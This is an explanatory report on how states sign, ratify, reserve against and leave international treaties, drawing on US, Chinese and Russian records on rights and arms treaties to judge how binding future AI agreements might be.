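# What signing without ratifying in rights and arms treaties predicts for AI agreements

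## How a state becomes bound by an international agreement

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. States usually join one in two steps. First, a representative signs the text, which endorses it but in most cases does not yet oblige the state to carry it out. Later the state ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, usually after its legislature has approved. Governments often sign but never ratify. Others ratify but attach conditions that exempt them from the burdensome parts.

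Governments have signed several AI agreements since 2023, most of them non-binding. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, have each left major treaties unratified decades after signing them. How much an AI agreement would constrain either country depends partly on the agreement's legal form and on the domestic process used to approve it.

### From negotiation to entry into force

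The rules for these steps are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which negotiators adopted in 1969. States first negotiate. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for a state by virtue of the office; other officials normally need a document called "full powers". The negotiators then adopt a text. Every participant must agree to it, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule.

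The effect of a signature depends on the treaty. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature alone binds a state if the treaty provides for that or the negotiating states intended it. If the treaty requires ratification, the state must also deposit a formal instrument with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, or exchange instruments with the other party. Ratification is therefore an act toward other states, and a vote in a national legislature only authorizes it. In the United States, the Senate consents to ratification, and the president then decides whether to ratify. A state that never signed can usually join in a single step by acceding, which has the same effect as ratification.

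A treaty may not bind anyone even after a state ratifies it. It enters into force on the terms set in its text, typically after a certain number of ratifications. If the text sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent first. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications or accessions, so although Britain ratified it in June 1971, it did not take effect until January 1980. During such a wait, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, and any of them can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

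Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they cannot use their own law to justify a failure to do so. A party can withdraw as the treaty's withdrawal clause allows. If the treaty has no such clause, a party has a right to withdraw only if the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

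Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. These rules give legal form to reciprocity, the ability to answer a breach in kind, which suits arms treaties well but does little for rights treaties. Article 60 also excludes provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, so a government may not respond to another's abuse of prisoners by abusing prisoners itself.

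### What a signature alone requires

A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has one duty. Article 18, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, obliges it to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. This requires much less than complying with the treaty. For example, a state that has signed a treaty to hand over a military base intact does not have to start withdrawing its troops while its parliament deliberates, but it may not demolish the base, because ratification would then be pointless.

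Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. One common test is whether an act would make it impossible or meaningless to perform the treaty later. By that standard, setting off a nuclear explosion after signing a test ban looks much more like a violation than leaving a criminal code unreformed after signing a rights treaty, since the state can still change the code after it ratifies.

A signatory's duty has no fixed end date and lasts until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force has the duty only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Read literally, these terms can keep the duty in place longer for a state that only signed a stalled treaty than for one that ratified it.

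Article 18 prescribes no form for making clear the intention not to become a party. In practice a government writes to the depositary, as the United States did in 2002 over the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. People call this "unsigning", which is a little misleading because the signature stays in the depositary's records and the letter ends only the interim duty. Nothing in the Vienna Convention stops a later government from ratifying. It is debatable whether a failed ratification vote in a legislature makes the intention clear enough without a letter.

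The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself on April 24, 1970, but has not ratified it. President Nixon asked the Senate for consent to ratification in 1971, in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate has never given it. The convention's rules therefore bind the United States only where they restate customary international law, the rules that arise from states' consistent practice and their sense of legal obligation. China and Russia are both parties to the convention.

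There is disagreement in Washington over how much of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reflects customary international law. Mulligan (2023) reports in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide from Congress's research service, that American courts and the executive branch generally treat the convention as custom on many matters. The guide also quotes Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, who told a Senate committee in 2016 that in the Senate's opinion the convention departs from custom "in important respects". An American official who wants to dispute the duties of a signatory therefore has at least some basis for doing so.

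Signature may still carry political weight, and more in some countries than in others. In *Signature*, a chapter on UN human rights treaties, Comstock (2021) argues that states whose legislatures impede ratification place more importance on signing because it is easier for them than ratifying. Those legislative barriers vary greatly between countries.

### Approval at home

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty before the president can ratify it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate faces no deadline, so a treaty can sit in committee for decades without a vote.

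The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the Congress's annual sessions, set China's rules in its 1990 treaty procedure law (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*). The committee decides whether to ratify peace and friendship treaties, agreements on borders, extradition or judicial assistance, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and agreements that the parties have agreed to ratify. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many other agreements alone, and some need only registration. Article 19 applies the same procedures to withdrawal, so on paper China's government needs the Standing Committee's approval to leave a treaty that the committee approved.

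The Communist Party's role makes this a different kind of hurdle from a Senate vote. State Council regulations issued in 2022 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, places all legislative work under the Party's centralized leadership. The plan does not list the 1990 treaty law among the laws to be revised.

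Russia's 1995 law on international treaties requires ratification by federal law for agreements on disarmament, defense, borders and human rights, and for any that would change existing legislation. The State Duma, the lower house, passes the bill by a majority of all its members, the Federation Council must then consider it, and the president signs it. Leaving such a treaty requires another federal law.

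In the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorizes the negotiation and signing of an agreement. It later adopts the decision to conclude the agreement, and conclusion is the EU's equivalent of ratification. The European Parliament must consent before that decision if the agreement covers a field in which it and the Council legislate jointly, which includes most regulation of the single market. Parliament has no vote on agreements that deal only with foreign and security policy. If an agreement goes beyond the EU's powers, the member states must ratify it as well.

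Britain has the lightest procedure of the five. Under a 2010 statute, the government lays a treaty before Parliament and may ratify it after 21 sitting days if neither house has voted against ratification. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can go ahead after explaining why. An objection from the House of Commons starts another 21 days, and the Commons can repeat it indefinitely. Parliament does not have to vote on the treaty, but it must pass a law if the treaty requires a change in British law.

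The reason a signed treaty goes unratified therefore varies by country. In the United States, the president may have wanted the treaty but could not get 67 votes in the Senate. In China, the legislature is not an independent obstacle. Russia's Duma held treaties up in the 1990s but has not been much of an obstacle since. In both countries, if a treaty stays unratified for years, the leadership most likely chose not to ratify it.

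### The four American forms

Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without the Senate's two-thirds vote. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an act of Congress, passed before or after the negotiation. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, for example to settle claims against foreign governments. Presidents also make executive agreements under the authority of earlier treaties. They can also avoid the vote by making a political commitment, a promise that the governments do not intend to be legally binding.

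| Form | What it needs | Binding in law | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Consent of two-thirds of senators present, then ratification | Yes | By notice under the treaty's terms; presidents have done this without the Senate |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses of Congress | Yes | By notice, subject to any conditions in the statute behind it |
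| Sole executive agreement | The president's own constitutional authority | Yes | Alone, by notice under the agreement's terms |
| Political commitment | A decision by the executive branch | No | Alone, at any time |

The Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. President Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by members of Congress without settling who has the power to end treaties. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding the president to withdraw from NATO without either a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

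Although the two-thirds vote makes a treaty hard to join, it doesn't obviously make leaving hard. Any statute that Congress passed to carry out the agreement tends to outlast a withdrawal, since a president cannot repeal a law. The Paris Agreement on climate change had no such statute of its own. President Obama joined it as an executive agreement in 2016, Trump left it in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump then withdrew again.

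No court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate, but by custom human rights and arms control agreements usually do. A statute also generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. The Senate has gone further, declaring when it consented to several arms treaties that it will consider such limits only as treaties. Past practice has not always matched that position, since both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons as a congressional-executive agreement. A binding cap on military AI would probably fall under the same statute, but a political commitment with identical wording would not, because it creates no legal obligation.

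Political commitments also used to be subject to little congressional oversight. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report and publish those that could significantly affect foreign policy. But the requirement exempts instruments that rest on defense or intelligence authorities, and that exemption would cover much of what governments might promise each other about military AI.

### Conditions on consent

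A state can also change what it agrees to when it ratifies a treaty. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of part of the treaty for that state. An understanding is a statement of how the state interprets a term, and a declaration is a statement of its policy or of how it will apply the treaty. The US Senate attaches all three kinds of statement to its consent, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them.

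The Vienna Convention defines a reservation as any statement that purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision, "however phrased or named", so an "understanding" that cuts back an obligation is legally a reservation. States may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. The convention leaves it to the other parties to object to reservations that break these limits, and it generally treats a state that has not objected within twelve months as having accepted the reservation.

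A reservation also releases the other parties from the same obligation toward the state that made it. If one state exempts its laboratories from inspection, another party need not open its own laboratories to that state's inspectors. This is a real disadvantage for the reserving state in an arms treaty but hardly one in a rights treaty, because no government gains much from permission to treat its own citizens worse.

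In the United States, courts will not apply a non-self-executing treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out. A treaty can have this status because of its wording or because the Senate made it a condition of consent. The status affects only the treaty's force inside the country. Mulligan also points to lower-court rulings that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, and to others suggesting that it cannot create crimes or raise taxes. On that view, a treaty that made an unlicensed AI training run a crime would need an act of Congress as well as the Senate's consent.

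### Three senses of "bind"

A commitment is binding in law when it creates an obligation under international law, and enforceable at home when the state's own courts, legislature or regulators can enforce it. It is followed in practice if it leads the state to act differently than it otherwise would, and symbolic if it does not, whatever its legal form.

The case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, shows that a treaty can bind a state under international law without binding its courts. The police who arrested Medellín had not told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty on consular relations requires. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had breached the treaty and had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court accepted that the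 ruling created an obligation under international law. But it held that the treaty provisions behind the ruling were not self-executing, and that a president's memorandum could not turn them into law that Texas courts had to apply. Congress did not pass a statute to implement the ruling, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Oklahoma's courts were not obliged to apply the ruling either, but in 2004 the state's governor cited it in commuting the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51.

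## What the United States, China and Russia have signed, ratified and reserved

The United Nations counts nine human rights treaties as core, and each has a committee of independent experts that reviews what the parties do. The table covers those nine, plus eight treaties on mass atrocities and weapons. It counts accessions as ratifications and uses "withdrawn" for states that took back a ratification or "unsigned" a treaty. Russia's entries before 1992 are Soviet acts, which Russia inherited, and China's Nationalist government signed the Genocide Convention in 1949. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for all of these treaties except the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, whose depositaries are the American, British and Russian governments.

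| Treaty and year of adoption | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination (ICERD), 1965 | Ratified Oct 21, 1994; signed Sep 28, 1966 | Ratified (acceded Dec 29, 1981) | Ratified Feb 4, 1969; signed Mar 7, 1966 |
| Civil and political rights (ICCPR), 1966 | Ratified Jun 8, 1992; signed Oct 5, 1977 | Signed only, Oct 5, 1998 | Ratified Oct 16, 1973; signed Mar 18, 1968 |
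| Economic, social and cultural rights (ICESCR), 1966 | Signed only, Oct 5, 1977 | Ratified Mar 27, 2001; signed Oct 27, 1997 | Ratified Oct 16, 1973; signed Mar 18, 1968 |
| Discrimination against women (CEDAW), 1979 | Signed only, Jul 17, 1980 | Ratified Nov 4, 1980; signed Jul 17, 1980 | Ratified Jan 23, 1981; signed Jul 17, 1980 |
| Torture (CAT), 1984 | Ratified Oct 21, 1994; signed Apr 18, 1988 | Ratified Oct 4, 1988; signed Dec 12, 1986 | Ratified Mar 3, 1987; signed Dec 10, 1985 |
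| Rights of the child (CRC), 1989 | Signed only, Feb 16, 1995 | Ratified Mar 2, 1992; signed Aug 29, 1990 | Ratified Aug 16, 1990; signed Jan 26, 1990 |
| Migrant workers (CMW), 1990 | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |
| Rights of persons with disabilities (CRPD), 2006 | Signed only, Jul 30, 2009 | Ratified Aug 1, 2008; signed Mar 30, 2007 | Ratified Sep 25, 2012; signed Sep 24, 2008 |
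| Enforced disappearance (CPED), 2006 | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |
| Genocide Convention, 1948 | Ratified Nov 25, 1988; signed Dec 11, 1948 | Ratified Apr 18, 1983; signed Jul 20, 1949 | Ratified May 3, 1954; signed Dec 16, 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Ratified Mar 5, 1970; signed Jul 1, 1968 | Ratified (acceded Mar 9, 1992) | Ratified Mar 5, 1970; signed Jul 1, 1968 |
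| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ratified Mar 26, 1975; signed Apr 10, 1972 | Ratified (acceded Nov 15, 1984) | Ratified Mar 26, 1975; signed Apr 10, 1972 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ratified Apr 25, 1997; signed Jan 13, 1993 | Ratified Apr 25, 1997; signed Jan 13, 1993 | Ratified Nov 5, 1997; signed Jan 13, 1993 |
| Nuclear test ban (CTBT), 1996 | Signed only, Sep 24, 1996 | Signed only, Sep 24, 1996 | Withdrawn Nov 3, 2023; ratified Jun 30, 2000 |
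| Landmine ban, 1997 | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | Withdrawn May 6, 2002; signed Dec 31, 2000 | Never signed | Withdrawn Nov 30, 2016; signed Sep 13, 2000 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Withdrawn Jul 18, 2019; signed Sep 25, 2013 | Ratified (acceded Jul 6, 2020) | Never signed |

### Who ratifies rights treaties

The United States has ratified three of the nine core treaties and signed another four without ratifying them. China has ratified six and signed one more without ratifying it. Russia has ratified all seven it signed. All three countries have neither signed nor ratified the conventions on migrant workers and enforced disappearance.

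The United States has not ratified some treaties that nearly every other country has joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which lists each country's dates and conditions, shows that the United States is the only country that has signed that treaty but not ratified it. Somalia and South Sudan, the last other holdouts, joined in 2015. Of the treaties the United States has signed but still not ratified, the oldest signatures are on the economic rights covenant, from October 1977, and the women's convention, from July 1980, according to *Ratification History*, a record of US dealings with the UN rights treaties.

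China has only one gap of this kind, the ICCPR, which covers fair trials, free speech, peaceful assembly and voting. These are the rights that would most constrain a one-party government. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* shows only five other states that have signed but not ratified the covenant: Comoros, Cuba, Nauru, Palau and Saint Lucia. The covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macao, because Britain and Portugal had extended it there and China agreed to leave it in place. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee, the covenant's expert body, urged Hong Kong to repeal the national security law that Beijing had imposed two years earlier, but the law is still in force.

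Among these three powers, it is mainly the United States that leaves rights treaties unratified. But the number of treaties a government has ratified doesn't measure how well it treats people. The Soviet Union had been bound by the covenant on civil and political rights for almost four years when it exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to Gorky without a trial in January 1980. China ratified the torture convention in 1988, but in 2015 the UN's Committee against Torture found that torture was still deeply entrenched in the country's criminal justice system, which relied too much on confessions.

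The table also doesn't show why a country hasn't ratified a treaty or what difference ratification would make. "Signed only" covers both American treaties stuck in the Senate and a Chinese one that the leadership has left waiting. The United States hasn't ratified the UN disability convention, but Americans with disabilities have relied on a broad domestic law against discrimination since 1990, sixteen years before the UN adopted the convention. A government that does ratify may likewise be promising only what it already does. Chinese or Russian ratification of an AI agreement would therefore be easier to get than American ratification, but on its own would be weak evidence that either government planned to change anything.

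### How long ratification takes

The fastest US ratification among the nine core human rights treaties took longer than the slowest completed by China, the Soviet Union or Russia. The United States took six and a half years to ratify the torture convention, 14 years and eight months for the ICCPR, and 28 years for the convention on racial discrimination, an average of about 16 years. It took almost 40 years to ratify the Genocide Convention, which is outside the nine. China's completed ratifications ranged from less than four months for the women's convention to three years and five months for the economic rights covenant. The Soviet Union took five years and seven months to ratify the two covenants, and neither it nor Russia has taken longer over any of the others.

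These figures cover only completed ratifications, so they understate every country's delays. China signed the ICCPR a little over 28 years ago and still hasn't ratified it, which is slightly longer than the United States took to ratify the convention on racial discrimination. The four pending American signatures are between 17 and 49 years old.

Part of the American delay came after the Senate had acted. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *U.S. Reservations, Declarations, and Understandings to Human Rights Treaties* traces the conditions on the Genocide Convention to the Congressional Record of February 1986 and those on the torture convention to October 1990. Ratification followed in November 1988 and October 1994. The government had waited for Congress to make each treaty's central crime a federal offense, which it did for genocide in 1988 and for torture committed abroad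 in 1994. The Senate approved the ICCPR in April 1992 on the understanding that no new laws were necessary, and ratification took only two more months. A government that ratifies slowly may therefore be taking the obligation seriously, while one that ratifies quickly may expect to change very little.

The United States ratified three weapons treaties faster than any of its core rights treaties, taking 20 months for the NPT, just under three years for the Biological Weapons Convention and a little over four for the Chemical Weapons Convention. China and Russia are also parties to all three. The exception is the nuclear test ban treaty, which needs ratification by 44 named states to enter into force. The Arms Control Association counts the United States, China and Russia among the nine still missing. The United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) reproduces a letter in which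 Russia's foreign minister withdrew the country's 2000 ratification but confirmed that it remained a signatory. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists changes up to July 2026, when Tonga joined, and shows no ratification by the United States or China.

### The conditions on American consent

A state can also ratify a treaty without accepting all of it, so a ratification date alone can mislead. When the United States ratified the convention on racial discrimination, the Senate reserved against the articles on hate speech where they conflict with the Constitution, against any duty to regulate private conduct beyond what American law already required, and against suits at the International Court of Justice. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Where the United States Stands on 10 International Human Rights Treaties* repeats an activist network's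 incorrect description of the United States as "bound by all provisions" of the convention.

The conditions on the ICCPR go further. The United States attached five reservations, five understandings and three numbered declarations, and the Dutch Treaty Database prints them in full. The reservations are these:

| Article of the covenant | What it requires | What the United States reserved |
|---|---|---|
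| 20 | A ban on war propaganda and on advocacy of hatred that incites violence or discrimination | No duty to restrict speech or association that the Constitution protects |
| 6 | No death sentences for crimes committed before the age of 18 | The right to impose them under present or future laws |
| 7 | No torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment | A duty only as far as the Constitution already forbids such treatment |
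| 15 | A lighter sentence for an offender if the law later reduces the penalty | No adherence to this clause |
| 10 and 14 | Separate treatment of juveniles in criminal justice | The right to treat juveniles as adults in exceptional circumstances, and an exemption for military volunteers under 18 |

Each of these reservations leaves an existing American law or practice unchanged. Some of the understandings have a similar effect under a milder name. One accepts unequal treatment by race, sex or religion if it is "at minimum, rationally related to a legitimate governmental objective", the most lenient test in American constitutional law. Sweden and Finland both replied that this was really a reservation. Another understanding leaves state and local governments to implement the covenant in the areas they control, with the federal government promising only to take "measures appropriate to the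 Federal system".

The first declaration probably matters most in practice. It makes Articles 1 through 27, which contain every right in the covenant, non-self-executing. An American who believes that a state prison has violated Article 7 cannot win a lawsuit on that ground, even for treatment that no reservation covers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), accepting that the covenant binds the United States under international law but finding that it did not create obligations enforceable in federal courts. Nor can that person petition the Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not joined the optional protocol that allows individual petitions. The United States did agree to let other governments bring complaints against it before the committee, but no government has ever used that procedure against any country.

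After its first review of the United States, in 1995, the committee concluded that the conditions taken together seemed designed to ensure that the country had accepted only what was already its law. That is a fair summary of the legal effect, but it leaves out two duties that ratification created. The United States has to report on its record and send officials to answer the committee's questions, as it did most recently in 2023.

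Conditions that only restate current law can also start to matter later. The Senate limited the torture convention's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment to what the Constitution prohibits, as it did with Article 7. In January 2005 Alberto Gonzales, then the nominee for attorney general, told senators that the treaty ban therefore did not cover foreigners the United States held overseas, because the relevant parts of the Constitution did not protect them there. That December Congress provided the missing protection by statute, forbidding such treatment of anyone in American custody, whatever their nationality or location.

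### China's refusal of outside judges

China attaches fewer conditions, and most of them concern who may judge its conduct. It made two reservations when it signed the torture convention in 1986 and confirmed both on ratification, according to *Convention against Torture*, the United Nations' list of the treaty's parties and their reservations. The reservations exempted China from the two procedures that would have let outsiders investigate or sue it without its consent.

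Under Article 20 of the Convention against Torture, if the Committee against Torture receives reliable information that a party is practicing torture systematically, it asks the government to respond. It may then appoint members to make a confidential inquiry, which can include a visit if the government agrees. The committee sends its findings to the government and may later publish a summary. Under Article 30, two parties that cannot settle a dispute by negotiation must go to arbitration if either asks. If they have not agreed on how to organize the arbitration within six months, either can take the case to the International Court of Justice.

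China broke no rule by refusing. The convention expressly lets states opt out of both procedures, and the United Nations list includes many that did, among them Israel, Pakistan and Oman. France opted out of the court but not the inquiry, and so did the United States. The Soviet Union had refused both at first, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government dropped its objections to the court in 1989, and Russia now accepts more outside review under this convention than either of the others:

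| Procedure under the torture convention | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry by the committee | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Suit by another party at the International Court of Justice | Refuses unless it consents to the particular case | Refuses | Accepts |
| Complaints by individuals | Does not accept | Does not accept | Accepts |

China still has to report to the committee, a duty no party can opt out of. The critical review in 2015 was based on that duty. The committee can question a Chinese delegation about a detention center but can't open an inquiry into one.

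China excluded the court in the same way when it joined the women's convention, the convention on racial discrimination and the Genocide Convention. Two of its other statements limit the rights themselves. In its statement on the child rights convention, China accepted Article 6, on the right to life, only as far as it fits the family planning provision of the Chinese constitution. In 1992 officials were enforcing a one-child limit, sometimes by forced abortion. In its statement on the economic rights covenant, China said it would apply the right to form and join trade unions consistently with its constitution, trade union law and labor law. Those laws allow only a single national federation under Communist Party leadership. The Netherlands objected to this statement in April 2002. The United States used the same drafting technique for Article 7 of the ICCPR, accepting the right but defining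 it by the domestic law that the right was supposed to check.

Yugoslavia sued the United States under the Genocide Convention in 1999 over NATO's bombing campaign, but the court dismissed the case within weeks because an American reservation required US consent. Russia had no such protection when Ukraine sued it in 2017 under the convention on racial discrimination. In January 2024 the court rejected most of Ukraine's claims but ruled that Russia had breached the convention in its handling of Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea. By then Russia had occupied the peninsula for almost ten years, and the judgment did not end the occupation. Accepting a court's jurisdiction exposes a state to an adverse ruling but does not ensure that the state will change its behavior.

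Whenever the United States or China has joined a rights treaty in the table that provides for compulsory suits before an international court, it has opted out of that provision. An AI agreement that left disputes to such a court would therefore require both to accept a term they have consistently declined. Inspection may be less of an obstacle, since both accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

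### The ban on executing people for crimes they committed as minors

Article 6 of the ICCPR forbids death sentences for crimes committed before the age of 18. That rule would have changed American law when the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, because three years earlier, in *Stanford v. Kentucky*, the Supreme Court had allowed states to execute people for murders committed at 16 or 17. The American reservation kept that power and exempted only pregnant women.

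The eleven European governments that filed objections between June and October 1993 all objected to this reservation. Several relied on Article 4, which does not let a state suspend the right to life even in an emergency that threatens the nation. They reasoned that a state that may not suspend the right in such an emergency should not be able to set it aside permanently by reservation. Seven of the eleven also objected to the reservation on cruel treatment. Germany and Italy instead interpreted that reservation as leaving American obligations unchanged.

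But ten of the eleven objecting states added that the covenant would remain in force between them and the United States, and Germany, the eleventh, did not say otherwise. Under the Vienna Convention, such an objection means that the disputed provision does not apply between the two states to the extent of the reservation, which is more or less what the reserving state wanted.

The Human Rights Committee tried to supply a stronger remedy in November 1994. Its General Comment 24 counted 150 reservations by 46 of the covenant's 127 parties. It argued that the usual system of objections works poorly for rights treaties, because other states often see no reason to object, and that the committee therefore had to judge for itself whether a reservation was compatible with the covenant's object and purpose. Its list of things that no state could reserve the right to do included three that each matched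 an American reservation: executing children, inflicting cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and permitting advocacy of racial hatred.

The contentious part was the committee's view that an invalid reservation would generally be "severable", meaning that the state would remain a party but lose the benefit of the reservation. Applied to Article 6, this meant that the United States had been obliged since 1992 not to execute juvenile offenders, even though it had refused that obligation in writing.

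The American government replied in March 1995. It denied that the covenant let the committee make binding rulings on reservations. It also argued that its reservations were an integral part of its consent, so if one were ineffective, the whole ratification could be too. Britain and France also criticized the comment. The American argument is stronger on consent, since it is hard to see how a state accepts an obligation by expressly rejecting it. The committee would reply that a government should not have the status of a party while refusing a rule central to the treaty. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a compromise. It presumes that a state whose reservation is invalid is a party without it, but lets the state rebut the presumption by making clear that it would not have joined on those terms, as the United States had already done.

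Severing a reservation can also lead a state to leave the treaty. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol on individual complaints and rejoined with a reservation excluding complaints from prisoners on death row. In 1999 the committee held the reservation invalid and took up a complaint from one of them, Rawle Kennedy. The country left the protocol altogether in 2000, so everyone else there also lost the right to complain.

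In the United States, the reservation worked as its drafters intended. Nevada had sentenced Michael Domingues to death for two murders he committed at 16, and in 1998 he argued that the covenant barred the sentence. Nevada's supreme court rejected his argument by three votes to two, relying on the reservation, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights later found that executing him would violate a rule so basic that no country could opt out of it, but the finding did not bind American courts. Between ratification in 1992 and the end of 2004, American states executed 17 people for crimes committed before the age of 18, the last of them Scott Hain in Oklahoma in April 2003.

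The Supreme Court ended the practice on March 1, 2005. In *Roper v. Simmons*, the case of a Missouri man who had committed murder at 17, it ruled five to four that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids death sentences for crimes committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion rested mainly on American evidence: 30 states had ruled out the juvenile death penalty, the others seldom used it, and adolescents are less culpable than adults. Missouri cited the Senate's 1992 reservation as evidence that the country had no consensus against the practice. The Court found this faint support at best, because five states had since abandoned the practice and Congress had left juveniles out of the federal death penalty in 1994.

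The majority cited the covenant and the child rights convention, which contains the same ban, but only to confirm a conclusion it had reached on other grounds. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the United States had not ratified one treaty and had entered a reservation to the other on this point, so both were evidence against the majority. He was right as a matter of treaty law. The two treaties may still have had some influence as evidence of world opinion, and that kind of influence does not depend on ratification, but the Court's opinion gives little reason to think they decided the case.

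China adopted a similar rule after ratifying the child rights convention in 1992 without reserving against its ban on the juvenile death penalty. In 1997 it revised its criminal code to end courts' power to impose suspended death sentences on 16- and 17-year-olds. The treaty may have prompted this change, or the change may have been part of a broader revision of the code that would have happened anyway.

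The United States has not withdrawn its reservation to Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bars the death penalty for crimes committed by people under 18. American practice has matched that ban since 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled such executions unconstitutional in *Roper v. Simmons*. If a later Court overturned *Roper*, the covenant as the US government interprets it would not prevent the executions from resuming.

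## Theory of why a state would sign a treaty and stop there

Signing a treaty attracts publicity immediately, while most of the burdens come with ratification. Scholars disagree mainly about what a government gains from each step and who at home can stop it.

### Approval from abroad

Hathaway (2002) argued that governments join human rights treaties partly for "expressive" benefits, the approval that comes from endorsing a principle. Outsiders monitor compliance with these treaties poorly, so a government gets the approval whether or not it complies. In later work Hathaway added aid, trade and investment to the possible rewards. The argument was about ratification, but it applies more strongly to signature, which brings similar publicity and almost no obligations.

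The ICCPR took ten years to collect the 35 ratifications it needed, as Simmons (2009) points out in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. If joining had no drawbacks, every government would have joined at once. Citizens and foreign governments also care about what a state does, and opponents at home can quote an insincere promise against the government. Simmons therefore limits the idea that states join for easy praise to "strategic ratifiers", governments that take a quick diplomatic benefit and discount the risk of later consequences. They should be most common where outsiders know little about a state's conduct. Most other members are "sincere ratifiers" that expect to comply. Simmons calls governments that support a treaty but fail to ratify it "false negatives", and the United States is the main example.

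There is also some doubt that ratifying brings rewards. *Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons, 2015) found almost no sign that states received extra aid, economic agreements or praise after they ratified.

### A willing leader and an unwilling legislature

Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a game on two levels. At Level I, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it. A side's "win-set" is the range of agreements its constituents would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

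Suppose two countries are negotiating a common cap on missiles. One legislature will approve any cap of 600 or more, and the other any cap of 800 or less, so any cap from 600 to 800 can pass. If the first country now requires a two-thirds vote, and the extra legislators it needs insist on at least 700, the range narrows to 700 to 800, which favors that country. If they insist on at least 850, no cap can pass. A difficult vote at home can therefore improve a country's terms or prevent an agreement. American negotiators used this as leverage in the Panama Canal talks, warning Panama that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

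Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a leader breaks a promise by choice, and involuntary defection when a leader promises in good faith and then loses the ratification vote. Foreign governments can't always tell which kind they are seeing, and a leader who has lost interest in a treaty may blame the legislature. Putnam also expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail.

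Simmons adds other "veto players", people or bodies whose opposition can stop a treaty. In a federation, state governments may resist rules on policing, schools or family law. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee found that a Tasmanian ban on sex between men violated the ICCPR, and two years later Australia gave its states more say before ratification. Independent courts can also discourage ratification, especially in common-law countries, where judges make law through precedent and a government can't easily predict or reverse how they will apply a treaty.

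Putnam's theory explains a failed vote better than the decision to sign. If negotiators knew exactly what would pass, they would never agree to a treaty that was bound to fail. A president who signs one anyway may have misjudged the Senate, may be hoping for a friendlier one, or may want the signature for its own sake. Comstock's argument that signing matters more to governments with obstructive legislatures fits the last possibility.

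### Binding later governments

A government may also accept outside enforcement to restrain its successors. *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik 2000) argued that governments weigh this benefit against the "sovereignty cost" of letting foreign judges overrule national law. A new democracy that fears a coup or an extremist election victory has the most to gain. An established democracy would give up the same control but gain little, since its institutions are already fairly safe.

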